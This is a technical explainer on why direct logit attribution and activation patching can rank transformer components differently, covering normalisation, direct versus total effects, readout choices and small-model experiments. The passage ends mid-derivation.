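# Activation patching and direct logit attribution: why they can disagree about which component matters

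## What each method computes

Activation patching and direct logit attribution are methods for finding which parts of a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, are responsible for a given output. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does by studying its internal computation. Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much one part adds to an output score. Activation patching replaces one part's internal activity with its activity on a different input and measures how the output changes. Researchers often run both on the same model, and the two can rank its parts differently.

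Activation patching and direct logit attribution (DLA) compute different quantities, so they can rank components differently without either ranking being wrong. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) ranked the attention heads of two language models with a variant of DLA and again with activation patching. The two top-ten lists shared 2 heads for Qwen3-8B and 3 for Gemma-3-12B.

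### The transformer as a sum

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position, it holds a vector (a list of numbers) that starts as a learned representation of that token. Each of the model's layers then adds to this vector. A layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and usually an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The running total is called the residual stream, and later layers read from it. A component is any part that adds a vector to the stream, whether an attention head, a whole attention layer or an MLP layer.

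*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small attention-only models and writes each attention layer's output as a sum of separate head outputs. The textbook description concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into the sum. The two forms are exactly equal, so treating heads as separate addends loses no accuracy.

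After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final position with a row of output weights for each token in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Write $e$ for the starting vector, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for what the components add at the final position, and $w_t$ for token $t$'s row of output weights. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment,

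$$r = e + c_1 + \dots + c_n, \qquad z_t = w_t \cdot r = w_t \cdot e + w_t \cdot c_1 + \dots + w_t \cdot c_n.$$

The DLA of component $c_i$ for token $t$ is its term in that sum, $w_t \cdot c_i$. Elhage and colleagues plotted this quantity for individual heads and called it the "logit effect". They related their approach to the "logit lens", a 2020 method by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, which applies the output weights to the whole stream partway through the model, whereas DLA applies them to one component's output at a time.

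Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no natural zero. Many researchers therefore use the margin (often called the logit difference), which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival answer. For answer $a$ and rival $b$, the component's contribution to the margin is $(w_a - w_b) \cdot c_i$. A component that adds 3 to both the "Paris" and "Rome" logits has a DLA of 3 on the Paris logit and 0 on the margin between them.

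Direct logit attribution sums only vectors at the final position. A head may perform an essential step at an earlier position, such as marking which word a name belongs to, but that step has no term of its own in the logit.

### The final normalisation

Real transformers rescale the stream just before applying the output weights. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation.

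Everything here except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, so it can move into the output weights. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes the result as an "effective readout vector" $u_t$ for each token, which gives

$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot r}{\sigma(r)} + \text{constant}, \qquad \text{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{u_t \cdot c}{\sigma(r)}.$$

The $\sigma(r)$ in the DLA formula is the number the model divided by on this input. Researchers store it from the run and treat it as fixed, which is called freezing the LayerNorm. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) does this for Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, holding the scale at its value on the unchanged input.

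As bookkeeping, this is still exact. The terms add up to the observed logit, apart from the constant. The approximation comes in when someone reads a term as a counterfactual, as what the logit would lose if the component were absent, because taking $c$ out of the stream also changes the divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define the exact direct effect by subtracting the component from the final stream and normalising again. In the notation above, the gap between the exact effect and DLA is

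$$\text{DE}(c) - \text{DLA}(c) = u_t \cdot (r - c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right).$$

The error depends on everything else in the residual stream. A component that contributes little itself can still have a sizeable effect if removing it rescales a large contribution from the rest of the stream.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the two numbers can differ. Suppose the normalisation divides a vector by its length, the stream is (6, 8), and the readout vector is (0, 1). The length is 10 and the logit is 0.8. A component that supplied (3, 4) of that stream has a DLA of 4/10, half the logit. Removing it leaves a stream of (3, 4), with length 5 and a logit of 4/5, which is still 0.8. The component's exact direct effect is zero because it lengthened the stream without changing its direction. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in a video model, raises this problem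 and reports that it isn't rare in that model. The part of the readout direction that lies along the stream has no influence on the logit, and it made up 32–44% of that direction over the range of logits observed.

The best measurement for language models comes from Baroni and colleagues, who computed both DLA and the exact direct effect for every attention head of GPT-2 Small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and the logit of the correct next token. On average, DLA missed the exact direct effect by about 49% of that effect's typical size, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The error fell to zero in a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, so the frozen scale caused the error. Although the average error is large, it doesn't show how many heads would change rank, because the ranking would stay the same if freezing inflated every head's score by the same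 factor.

### Patching, step by step

Activation patching needs two inputs. The receiver is the input whose run the researcher alters, and the donor is the input that supplies the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with "The Colosseum is in" as the receiver and "The Louvre is in" as the donor:

1. Run the model on the donor and store the output of one component, say the MLP in layer 10.
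2. Run the model on the receiver. When the computation reaches that MLP, throw away its output and insert the stored vector.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual. Every later head, every later MLP and the final normalisation recompute on the altered stream.
4. Compare the output with that of an ordinary receiver run, for instance through the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".
5. Repeat for each component of interest.

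DLA has no counterpart to the third step. It takes one finished run and splits up the final sum, so nothing recomputes.

Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation, among other names. Heimersheim and Nanda list many earlier users, including Vig and colleagues (2020), who applied causal mediation analysis to gender bias in language models, and Geiger and colleagues (2021), who used interchange interventions to test whether a network's internals match a proposed causal model.

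Most papers label the two inputs "clean" and "corrupted" instead of receiver and donor. The clean input is one on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input is a close variant on which it does not. Either can be the receiver:

| Procedure | Donor | Receiver | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Clean | Corrupted | The patched activation is enough to restore the behaviour |
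| Noising | Corrupted | Clean | The behaviour depends on the patched activation |

The labels "clean" and "corrupted" are arbitrary for the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, since the model has a correct answer to both. The terms "receiver" and "donor" don't imply that either prompt is damaged.

A component's activation patching score can depend on the direction of the patch, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. Suppose a later component C produces the right answer only if components A and B both deliver clean signals. Denoising A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, and noising A alone does nothing, because B still delivers a clean signal. A component that scores zero in one direction can therefore score high in the other.

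An activation patching result also depends on the pair of inputs. If we replace the Louvre sentence with an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence, patching finds where the model represents the language. With a prompt about the leader of Germany and one about the leader of the United States, patching finds components that handle the difference between the two politicians. It misses any component that favours country names in general, because that component does the same thing on both inputs. DLA on the logit of "Germany" would count that component's full direct contribution.

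### Direct, indirect and total effects

A component can influence the output directly, because its vector stays in the residual stream until the output weights multiply it, and indirectly, because later components read the vector and change what they add. Ignoring normalisation, Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as $W_U(a + R(a))$, where $a$ is a head's output, $W_U$ is the matrix of output weights, and $R(a)$ is the contribution of everything computed afterwards. The term $W_U a$ is the direct part and $W_U R(a)$ is the indirect part.

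For a patch that replaces the receiver's vector $c_R$ with the donor's vector $c_D$, the definitions are as follows. The total effect is the change in the output when everything later recomputes. The direct effect is the change when only this one term of the final sum is different and all other components keep their outputs from the receiver run. The indirect effect is the remainder. If the final scale stays frozen at $\sigma$, and $u_m = u_a - u_b$ is the readout vector for the margin, the total effect splits exactly:

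$$\text{total} = \underbrace{\frac{u_m \cdot (c_D - c_R)}{\sigma}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \text{ later}} \frac{u_m \cdot (k' - k)}{\sigma}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Here $k$ is what a later component added in the ordinary receiver run and $k'$ is what it added in the patched run. Suppose the patch changes a head's contribution to the margin from −1 to +2, and in response a later MLP's contribution drops from +1 to −0.5. The direct effect is +3, the indirect effect is −1.5, and the total effect on the margin is +1.5. The indirect effect can also have the same sign as the direct effect, or be the whole effect. For example, a patch at an earlier position has no direct effect on the prediction at the final position, so it can affect that prediction only through later attention heads.

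Replacing $c_D$ with zero in the direct term and reversing the sign gives the DLA formula. DLA therefore measures a component's direct effect relative to its absence, whereas patching measures its total effect relative to the same component's output on another input. These two differences are separable. Subtracting a component's DLA on the receiver from its DLA on the donor compares the two inputs while still excluding effects through later components. Path patching, a refinement that Heimersheim and Nanda also describe, restricts a patch to one chosen target, and it isolates the direct effect when that target is the final output.

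### Scoring a patch

The readout is a single number computed from the full set of logits at the end of a patched run. Three readouts matter most here, and all of them use the margin $m = z_a - z_b$, where $a$ is the donor's answer and $b$ is the receiver's.

The simplest is the margin change, $m_{\text{patched}} - m_R$, in units of logits. Recovery expresses the same change as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

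$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_R}{m_D - m_R}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the margin, and 1 means that the margin reached the donor's value. Values below 0 and above 1 are possible. The flip rate is the share of receiver-donor pairs in which the patch changes which token has the highest logit. Some researchers count only flips to the donor's answer.

Invented numbers for the Colosseum prompt make the differences visible. After "The Colosseum is in", the word "the" is a perfectly good continuation.

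| Token | Logit, ordinary receiver run | Logit, patched run |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10 | 10 |
| "Rome" | 9.5 | 8 |
| "Paris" | 6 | 9 |

The patch raises the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" from −3.5 to +1. If the donor's margin is +4, recovery is 4.5/7.5, or 60%. The patch puts "Paris" above "Rome", but the top token is "the" both before and after, so this pair does not count as a flip. A sign change in the margin between two answers counts as a flip only when no third token outscores both.

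### Five choices

Typical uses of the two methods differ on five points at once:

| Choice | Usual in DLA | Usual in activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token's logit or margin | Either | Margin, or the probability or accuracy of the answer |
| Level or contrast | Level: the contribution on one input | Contrast: one input against another |
| Direct or total effect | Direct | Total |
| Final normalisation | Frozen | Recomputed |
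| Continuous or discrete readout | Continuous | Either |

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Their DLA projects each component onto the output weights of the correct symbol, which gives the component's direct contribution to that symbol's logit. For patching, they used denoising patches on pairs of prompts that illustrate opposite rules and scored each patch by the share of lost accuracy it restored, so the readout on each prompt is discrete. They also trained models to refuse one of the tasks and looked at which patches turned an answer into a refusal. The two measurements therefore differ in the quantity they score, in whether they measure a level or a contrast, in whether they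 capture direct or total effects, and in the readout. Bruijns and colleagues still found that the results converged, so methods that differ in these ways don't always rank components differently.

Each choice in the table is optional. For example, Gema and colleagues built a contrast into DLA without a second input. They take what a head adds to the answer's logit from the relevant passage and subtract what it adds from other text of the same length.

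The last row causes the most confusion, since people can easily say "patching" when they mean "flips". Patching is the intervention, and a flip is one way of scoring it. In the Colosseum example, the same patched run changes the margin by 4.5 but doesn't flip the prediction. A researcher who compares a component's DLA with its flip rate has changed both the method and the readout, and a disagreement could come from either. Adding the margin change takes almost no extra work, because the margin can be computed from the same logits used to check for a flip.

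## What the algebra says about shares, differences and flips

Some of the disagreement between DLA and activation patching comes from arithmetic and would remain in a model with no effects through later components. We can isolate this part by assuming that each component affects the output only through its own term in the final sum, and that the final normalisation divides by the same $\sigma$ in every run. Real transformers meet neither condition exactly, but even in this simplified model the two methods can rank the components in opposite orders.

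### Levels, contrasts and the flip condition

Let A be the receiver's answer and B the donor's. The margin in this section is A's logit minus B's, so it starts out positive on the receiver, and a patch that makes the model prefer B pushes it below zero. (The recovery formula given earlier used the opposite sign, which cancels in the fraction.) On input $x$, component $i$ adds $g_i(x)$ to the margin:

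$$g_i(x) = \frac{(u_A - u_B)\cdot c_i(x)}{\sigma}, \qquad m(x) = g_0(x) + g_1(x) + \dots + g_n(x).$$

Here $g_0$ covers the starting vector and any constants, and $g_i(x)$ is component $i$'s DLA on the margin. This DLA is a level because it describes a single input.

Patching component $i$ swaps $g_i(R)$ for $g_i(D)$ and leaves every other term as it was, so the margin moves by a contrast:

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m(R) = g_i(D) - g_i(R).$$

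Setting the component's output to zero changes the margin by $-g_i(R)$, so zero ablation and margin DLA contain the same information in this model. Mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, changes the margin by the average of $g_i$ minus $g_i(R)$. Heimersheim and Nanda treat both ablations as variants of patching. The formulas support this, because each intervention replaces the receiver's value with a reference value (zero, the average or the donor's value). The choice of reference determines what the result means. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning for the model.

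The levels on the receiver sum to its margin, and the contrasts sum to the gap between the two margins. If both prompts end in the same token at the same position, the starting vector cancels and the recoveries of the separate patches add up to exactly 1. If the total on a real model is far from 1, the simplified model doesn't fit it.

If A and B are the only candidates, a patch flips the prediction when

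$$g_i(R) - g_i(D) > m(R).$$

With a full vocabulary, the same condition applies to each rival token, so the top token changes if the patch reduces A's lead over any of them by more than that lead. The reduction comes from the patched component, but the lead it must exceed is the receiver's whole margin, which depends on everything else the model computed.

### A large share of the logit, a small share of the margin

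In the first example, a model has one MLP and one attention layer, which add these amounts to the two logits:

| | To A, receiver | To B, receiver | To A, donor | To B, donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Attention | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 10 |

The MLP supplies 60% of A's logit on the receiver (6 of 10 points), so a researcher who ranks components by their share of the correct logit puts it first. However, the MLP also adds 5.5 points to B's logit, so it supplies only 0.5 points of the 3.5-point margin between A and B, and attention supplies the other 3.

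Patching the MLP changes its contribution to the margin from +0.5 to −0.5. The margin falls to 2.5, and the model still answers A. Patching attention changes its contribution from +3 to −3. The margin falls to −2.5, and the model answers B. Attention has the smaller share of the logit, but only its patch flips the answer. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports the same pattern in small transformers trained on addition. The feed-forward layer supplied about 60% of the correct logit at one digit position, but patching attention flipped about five times as many predictions as patching the feed-forward layer.

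Running DLA on the margin removes this disagreement. The MLP then accounts for 14% of the margin and attention for 86%, and patching each one gives the same recovery. They match exactly because each component's contribution to the margin has the same size but opposite sign on the donor and receiver inputs, so the difference between the two inputs is twice the size of the contribution on either one. The two methods can still disagree on pairs without this symmetry.

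The 60% is also partly arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every token's logit changes no probability. If 5 of the points the MLP adds to A's logit are also added to every other token's, removing them cuts the MLP's share of A's logit to 20%. One remedy is to subtract the average token's output weights before projecting. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which traces attributions backwards through a model, does this when the target is a single token but skips it for a logit difference, where the constant cancels.

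Centring on the average token doesn't show which component separates A from B. Suppose A and B are both digits, and the MLP and attention each add about zero to the average token. The centred scores are still 6 and 4, so the MLP still gets 60% of the credit. That share is a reasonable answer to "why A?", because the MLP helps rule out tokens that aren't digits, but it is a poor answer to "why A and not B?".

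Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, made this distinction for input words. Given "Can you stop the dog from", a model predicts "barking". Standard attribution methods often attribute the prediction mostly to the word just before it, "from", which explains why the model chose a verb ending in "-ing" but not why it chose this verb. To explain why the model predicted a target rather than a named alternative, the foil, Yin and Neubig compute the attribution on the difference between the two outputs. The word "dog" counts in favour of "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking".

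They tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, where simple rules identify the word that decides which version is correct. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched those words better than ordinary scores, which in some cases did no better than random numbers. They scored input words rather than components, so the experiment supports the choice of target but does not test DLA. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) makes the connection to components by defining "direct logit difference attribution", which is DLA on the margin, and relating it to contrastive attribution.

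A margin score depends on which rival token is used. Suppose the example has a third token C, and on the receiver the MLP adds 0 to C and attention adds 3.5. The MLP then supplies 6 points of the margin of A over C and attention supplies 0.5, so the ranking reverses again. The corresponding patching experiment needs a donor whose answer is C.

### The same contribution on both inputs

Margin DLA can still disagree with patching. In the second example, a component adds 5 to the margin on both inputs, while the rest of the model adds −2 on the receiver and −8 on the donor, so the margins are 3 and −3. The component's DLA is 5, which is more than the receiver's whole margin. Patching it changes nothing, because the donor supplies the same value. Zeroing it lowers the margin from 3 to −2, so the model answers B.

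The opposite case is a component that adds nothing on the receiver and −5 on the donor:

| Adds on receiver | Adds on donor | Margin DLA on receiver | Patch effect | Zero-ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

In both rows, the patch effect equals the donor's DLA minus the receiver's. DLA on a single run shows which components keep A's logit above B's on that input, whereas patching shows which ones make the model treat the two inputs differently. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example about political leaders, the component that favours country names in general has a high DLA, but it is the same on both inputs, so the difference is zero.

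A trained language model shows much the same pattern. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, in Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect and compared several ways of replacing their values at the final position:

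- Zeroing them reduced the margin between the right and the wrong letter by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.
- Replacing them with their values from another capital question changed the margin by about 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter.
- Replacing them with their average over the other questions also had almost no effect.

The neurons' activations explain the gap. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing them therefore changed their values much more than patching in any donor's values did. Zeroing the same neurons also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions, so an effect that carries over to new prompts doesn't show that a component carries information specific to each prompt.

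Yavuz didn't compute DLA, and these neurons probably don't work like the component in the second example, which adds a constant to the margin. A constant push towards the letter A would help when A is right and hurt when B is right, but the same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options. A steady signal that later layers use to amplify whichever letter is right would fit these results better. Both the example and the experiment show a high dependence on the level and almost none on the contrast, but their mechanisms may differ.

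### Counting flips

The third example keeps the intervention the same and changes only the readout. Suppose every receiver in a dataset has a margin of 3. Patching component P lowers every margin by 2, which gives a mean shift of 2.0 and a flip rate of 0%. Patching component Q lowers a tenth of the margins by 6 and leaves the others alone, which gives a mean shift of 0.6 and a flip rate of 10%. P ranks first by mean shift, and Q ranks first by flip rate.

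The order by flips depends on the dataset. Keep the mean margin at 3, but let half of the receivers have a margin of 1 and half a margin of 5:

| Component | Mean shift | Flip rate, all margins 3 | Flip rate, half 1 and half 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0% | 50% |
| Q | 0.6 | 10% | 10% |

P now flips every receiver with a margin of 1. Neither component's effect on the margin has changed. In general, the flip rate is the share of pairs for which the patch lowers the margin by more than the receiver's margin. If a component lowers every margin by the same amount $d$, this becomes

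$$\text{flip rate} = \text{share of receivers with } m(R) < d,$$

which is the cumulative distribution of the margins, evaluated at $d$. A small increase in $d$ can have no effect on the flip rate where there are few margins near $d$, and a large effect where there are many.

Researchers often select prompts that the model answers correctly and with some confidence, which lowers flip rates. In a second experiment, Yavuz kept only questions with an initial margin of at least 1 logit, so an intervention had to move the margin by at least that much to cause a flip. Each question took two steps to answer. In one, the intermediate answer is "Simba", the main character of *The Lion King*, and the final answer is "Scar". Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with their values from the question for the first step alone, and counted a flip when the intermediate answer's logit rose above the final answer's. This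 happened in 28 of 32 cases across three small language models. The four that didn't flip all had initial margins of at least 4.6 logits. Larger margins take a larger change to flip, which would produce this pattern, but there were only four such cases, each with a different question, so other explanations are possible.

Flip rates also miss components that change the answer only in combination. Contrasts add, so two components that each lower a margin of 3 by 2 will together lower it to −1. Each has a flip rate of 0%, but the pair has a flip rate of 100%. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and the smallest subset that flipped the answer contained four. Each neuron alone would therefore have a flip rate of zero, although the margin fell gradually as Yavuz patched more of them.

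Even in an additive model, the flip rate can depend on which input receives the patch. Suppose the receiver has a margin of 1, the donor has a margin of −6, and a component has a contrast of −3. Patching the component into the receiver moves the margin by 3, from 1 to −2, which flips the answer. Patching it the other way also moves the margin by 3, but from −6 to −3, so the answer stays the same.

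### Khemais's theorem on patching and ablation

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a formal version of the distinction between levels and contrasts. The model is a fixed computation plus a sum of "carriers". Each carrier is a fixed direction $v_i$ multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input, and a linear readout decides between two answers. If $\beta_i$ is the effect of one unit of $v_i$ on the readout, the theorem gives

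$$\text{patch: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(D) - \alpha_i(R)], \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(R).$$

Patching changes the readout by the difference between the carrier's contributions on the source and receiver prompts, while ablation changes it by the carrier's contribution on the receiver prompt alone. Either change can be large when the other is small. Each intervention flips the answer only if it changes the readout by more than the receiver's margin.

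Khemais's ablation edits the model's weights to remove a direction from a component's output on every input, whereas patching changes one run. For a single component, Khemais proves that the weight edit gives the same result as making the corresponding change to the activation and recomputing everything after it. In five trained networks, the two procedures agreed to within 0.00001 logits.

Khemais compares patching with ablation and does not mention DLA. Equating the theorem's "level" with DLA on the margin is an inference from the formulas. If the readout is the margin and the carrier is a component's whole output, $\beta_i\,\alpha_i(R)$ is $g_i(R)$ from above. The match is looser in Khemais's experiments, because they remove only the directions along which a component's output varies between donors and receivers, while DLA also counts the rest of the output.

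The theorem leads to a construction in which patching any one carrier flips the answer, but ablating any one carrier does not. In the simplest version, with signs reversed to match the convention used here, the receiver has a margin of 1, and two carriers each contribute 0.5 of it. On the donor, each carrier contributes −1, for a margin of −2.

- Patching either carrier replaces +0.5 with −1. The margin falls from 1 to −0.5 and the answer flips.
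- Ablating either carrier replaces +0.5 with 0. The margin falls to 0.5 and the answer stays the same.

The construction works for any larger number of carriers, with a constant that keeps the receiver's margin at 1. It also works with a single carrier that adds 0.5 on the receiver and −1 on the donor, with a constant of 0.5. The margins are then 1 and −0.5, and patching the carrier flips the answer but ablating it doesn't. This happens because the donor's value is on the other side of zero, so a patch moves the margin three times as far as an ablation. Khemais attributes the result to redundancy, meaning that the remaining carriers protect the answer when one is gone. Redundancy can produce this pattern, but the pattern isn't evidence of redundancy, because it also occurs with a single carrier.

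The construction also doesn't explain recoveries above 1, where a patch overshoots the donor's margin, although Khemais links the two. With $n$ carriers, each patch covers 1.5 points of a gap of $1.5n$, so its recovery is $1/n$. When contrasts add up to the gap, a recovery above 1 requires another term whose contrast has the opposite sign. Outside the additive model, later components that amplify the patch can also cause it.

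To see whether trained networks show the dissociation, Khemais trained small transformers to look up the value paired with a key. A marker in the prompt indicates whether the displayed token is the key itself or a substitute that the network must first convert back to the key. Prompts in the two formats can have the same correct answer but require different processing. These networks have no final normalisation, so the linear readout is exact. In one of them, patching the output of the first layer's MLP flipped 85% of predictions, with a median recovery of 1.04. Ablating the same MLP had a clearly smaller effect, but it still caused errors on 43% of inputs in the receiver's format, so the dissociation is milder here than in the construction.

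Ablation can measure a contrast if the researcher runs it on both inputs. Deleting a component lowers the receiver's margin by $g_i(R)$ and the donor's by $g_i(D)$, and the difference between the two is the contrast. If a set of components carries the entire contrast, deleting the set leaves both inputs with the same margin, so the network treats them alike. Khemais calls this conditional collapse. In one network, deleting a direction from a single head made the network convert the displayed token on 93% of prompts that didn't call for conversion, while accuracy stayed at 96% on prompts that did. A researcher who tested only one format would have judged the head essential or dispensable, depending on the format. Also deleting part of the same layer's MLP reversed the pattern. The network failed to convert the token on 98% of prompts that called for conversion and answered almost all the others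 correctly.

### How far the additive model holds

Khemais also works out how the additive model fails within one layer. An attention head writes to the residual stream, and the MLP in the same layer reads a normalised copy of that stream. Ablating the head therefore changes the MLP's output, which the additive model holds fixed. Let $r$ be the stream that the MLP reads, $\eta$ the part of the head's output that the ablation removes, and $h$ the normalisation followed by the MLP. If the MLP itself stays intact, the missing term is

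$$\Delta = h(r - \eta) - h(r) = -Dh(r)\,\eta - \text{remainder},$$

where $Dh(r)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ at $r$. When the curvature of $h$ is bounded, the remainder shrinks with the square of the size of $\eta$. The leading term shrinks only in proportion to $\eta$, as the head's direct effect does, so the additive model isn't automatically accurate for small heads. The missing term is zero when the researcher ablates only the MLP, because nothing else in the same layer reads its output.

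Khemais compared the size of this interaction with how often the additive model predicted the edited network's answer, and withdrew an initial cutoff after testing more sets of ablated components. In the first 14 sets, across five networks, the additive model met the accuracy criteria for every set with an interaction below 6.78 logits and failed them for every set above 9.95, with no sets in between. Khemais then fixed that rule and applied it to all 39 possible sets, 25 of them new. Nine sets broke the rule, and seven fell between 6.78 and 9.95 logits.

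Larger interactions still went with worse predictions, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across the 39 sets and −0.85 across the 25 new ones. Khemais also found a correlation of −0.90 across 15 sets from a network trained on a different lookup task, but had to loosen the criterion for counting a component as a carrier to get enough sets to compare. The 39 sets come from only five networks and overlap heavily, so they are weaker evidence than 39 independent tests. They support using the interaction to rank cases by how far to trust the additive model, but they don't provide a threshold.

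Patching in both directions gives a more general check. In an additive model, moving a component's output from donor to receiver and from receiver to donor changes the margin by equal and opposite amounts. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define an interaction term that measures any departure from this. If $m(R \leftarrow D)$ is the receiver's margin after a patch from the donor, and $m(D \leftarrow R)$ is the reverse, then

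$$\text{INT} = [m(R) - m(R \leftarrow D)] - [m(D \leftarrow R) - m(D)].$$

The interaction term is provably zero if the later computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the relevant range, or if the effects of the component and of everything else add. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of how much the component's output differs between the inputs, how much the rest of the stream differs, and the greatest curvature of the later computation. The effects should therefore be closer to additive when the prompts are similar.

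Their measurements on GPT-2 Small agree. For subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, the rankings of attention heads from the two directions had a correlation of 0.996. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, the correlation was 0.92 if the second prompt swapped the names and 0.51 if it differed more. It fell to 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 Medium. Hand-built models can be misleading here, because in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from short programs, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and input pair that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested.

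Yavuz's subsets provide another check on additivity, because summing the effects of single neurons predicts the effect of each group. For the capital-city questions, the predictions were almost perfect. For the two-step questions, they ranked the groups well but were too high, with the groups having about 80% of the predicted effect on average.

Passing the two-way test doesn't rule out indirect effects. Suppose a head adds some amount to the margin directly, and a later MLP responds by adding twice that amount. The later computation is affine, so patches in the two directions have equal and opposite effects, and the interaction is zero. But each patch changes the margin by three times the difference in the head's DLA between the two inputs.

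## Experiments on small transformers trained for one task

Small transformers trained on a single task come close to the additive model above, because they have few layers and researchers often build them without normalisation. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Gabriel Smithline and Chris Mascioli trained one-layer networks of this kind. They report in an appendix that DLA and activation patching ranked the network's two components in opposite orders, and offer an explanation.

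### Adding 7 to a three-digit number

The task is to add 7 to any number from 000 to 999. The network reads the digits with the ones first and writes the answer in the same order, so for 593 + 7 = 600 it reads 3, 9, 5 and writes 0, 0, 6, 0. The last output digit, the overflow, is 1 only when the sum reaches 1,000. The network must add 7 at the ones position, then either add 1 for a carry or copy the input digit at every later position.

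The network has an attention layer with four heads, followed by an MLP. Smithline and Mascioli trained it from five random seeds, and it averaged 100% accuracy. It has no normalisation, so a frozen scale can't have caused the disagreement.

For patching, they paired inputs that need different operations at the same output position, such as adding 1 and copying. They used roughly 200 to 400 pairs for each of the tens, hundreds and overflow positions. In each pair, they replaced one input's attention output or MLP output with the other's, at that position only, and counted a flip whenever the predicted token changed.

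The 60% figure from the previous section is the MLP's share of the correct logit for the tens digit. Patching the MLP flipped only about 10% of tens-digit predictions, while patching attention flipped about 50%.

At the hundreds digit, however, patching the MLP flipped more predictions than patching attention. The same happened in a network with a gated MLP and in one with a gated mixture of experts, which sends each token to one of four smaller MLPs, but not in one with an ungated mixture of experts. One possible reason is that a carry reaches the hundreds digit only if the tens digit is 9 and the ones digit produces a carry, and an MLP is well suited to combining two conditions. Smithline and Mascioli don't test this explanation.

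The flip rates for the later digits also come from few distinct inputs. Only 70 of the 1,000 numbers carry into the hundreds and only 7 carry into the overflow, so 200 or more pairs must reuse the same numbers many times.

### What zeroing each component adds

Smithline and Mascioli also set each component's output to zero and measured accuracy averaged over the four output digits. Accuracy fell to 11.9% without the MLP and to 32.3% without attention. The MLP therefore looks more important, which agrees with DLA but not with the flip rate at the tens digit.

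However, the gap between 11.9% and 32.3% comes from the overflow digit. The overflow is 0 for 993 of the 1,000 inputs, so a network that always answers 0 gets 99.3% of them right. Each of the other three digits is spread evenly over ten values, so a fixed guess gets 10% right. The average is

$$\frac{99.3 + 10 + 10 + 10}{4} = 32.3\%.$$

Without attention, a one-layer network can use only the latest token at each position, so its accuracy at the ones, tens and hundreds digits must be about 10%. Smithline and Mascioli report that accuracy without the MLP is also about 10% at every position. Removing either component therefore leaves the network at chance on the tens digit, so ablation doesn't rank one above the other there. They warn that the score at the overflow digit without attention may partly reflect how rarely that digit is 1.

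### Does attention carry the deciding information?

Smithline and Mascioli explain the disagreement by saying that attention carries the information that separates the competing answers, while the MLP contributes more in absolute size. The first worked example in the previous section shows that this is arithmetically possible. But they report DLA only for the correct logit, not for the margin, so they haven't shown directly how much each component helps separate the two answers.

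The MLP's flip rate does support their explanation. Nothing comes after the MLP in this network, so patching it changes only its own term in the final sum. Let $e$, $a$ and $f$ be the starting vector, the attention output and the MLP output at the tens position. Patching the MLP gives the stream

$$e_R + a_R + f_D,$$

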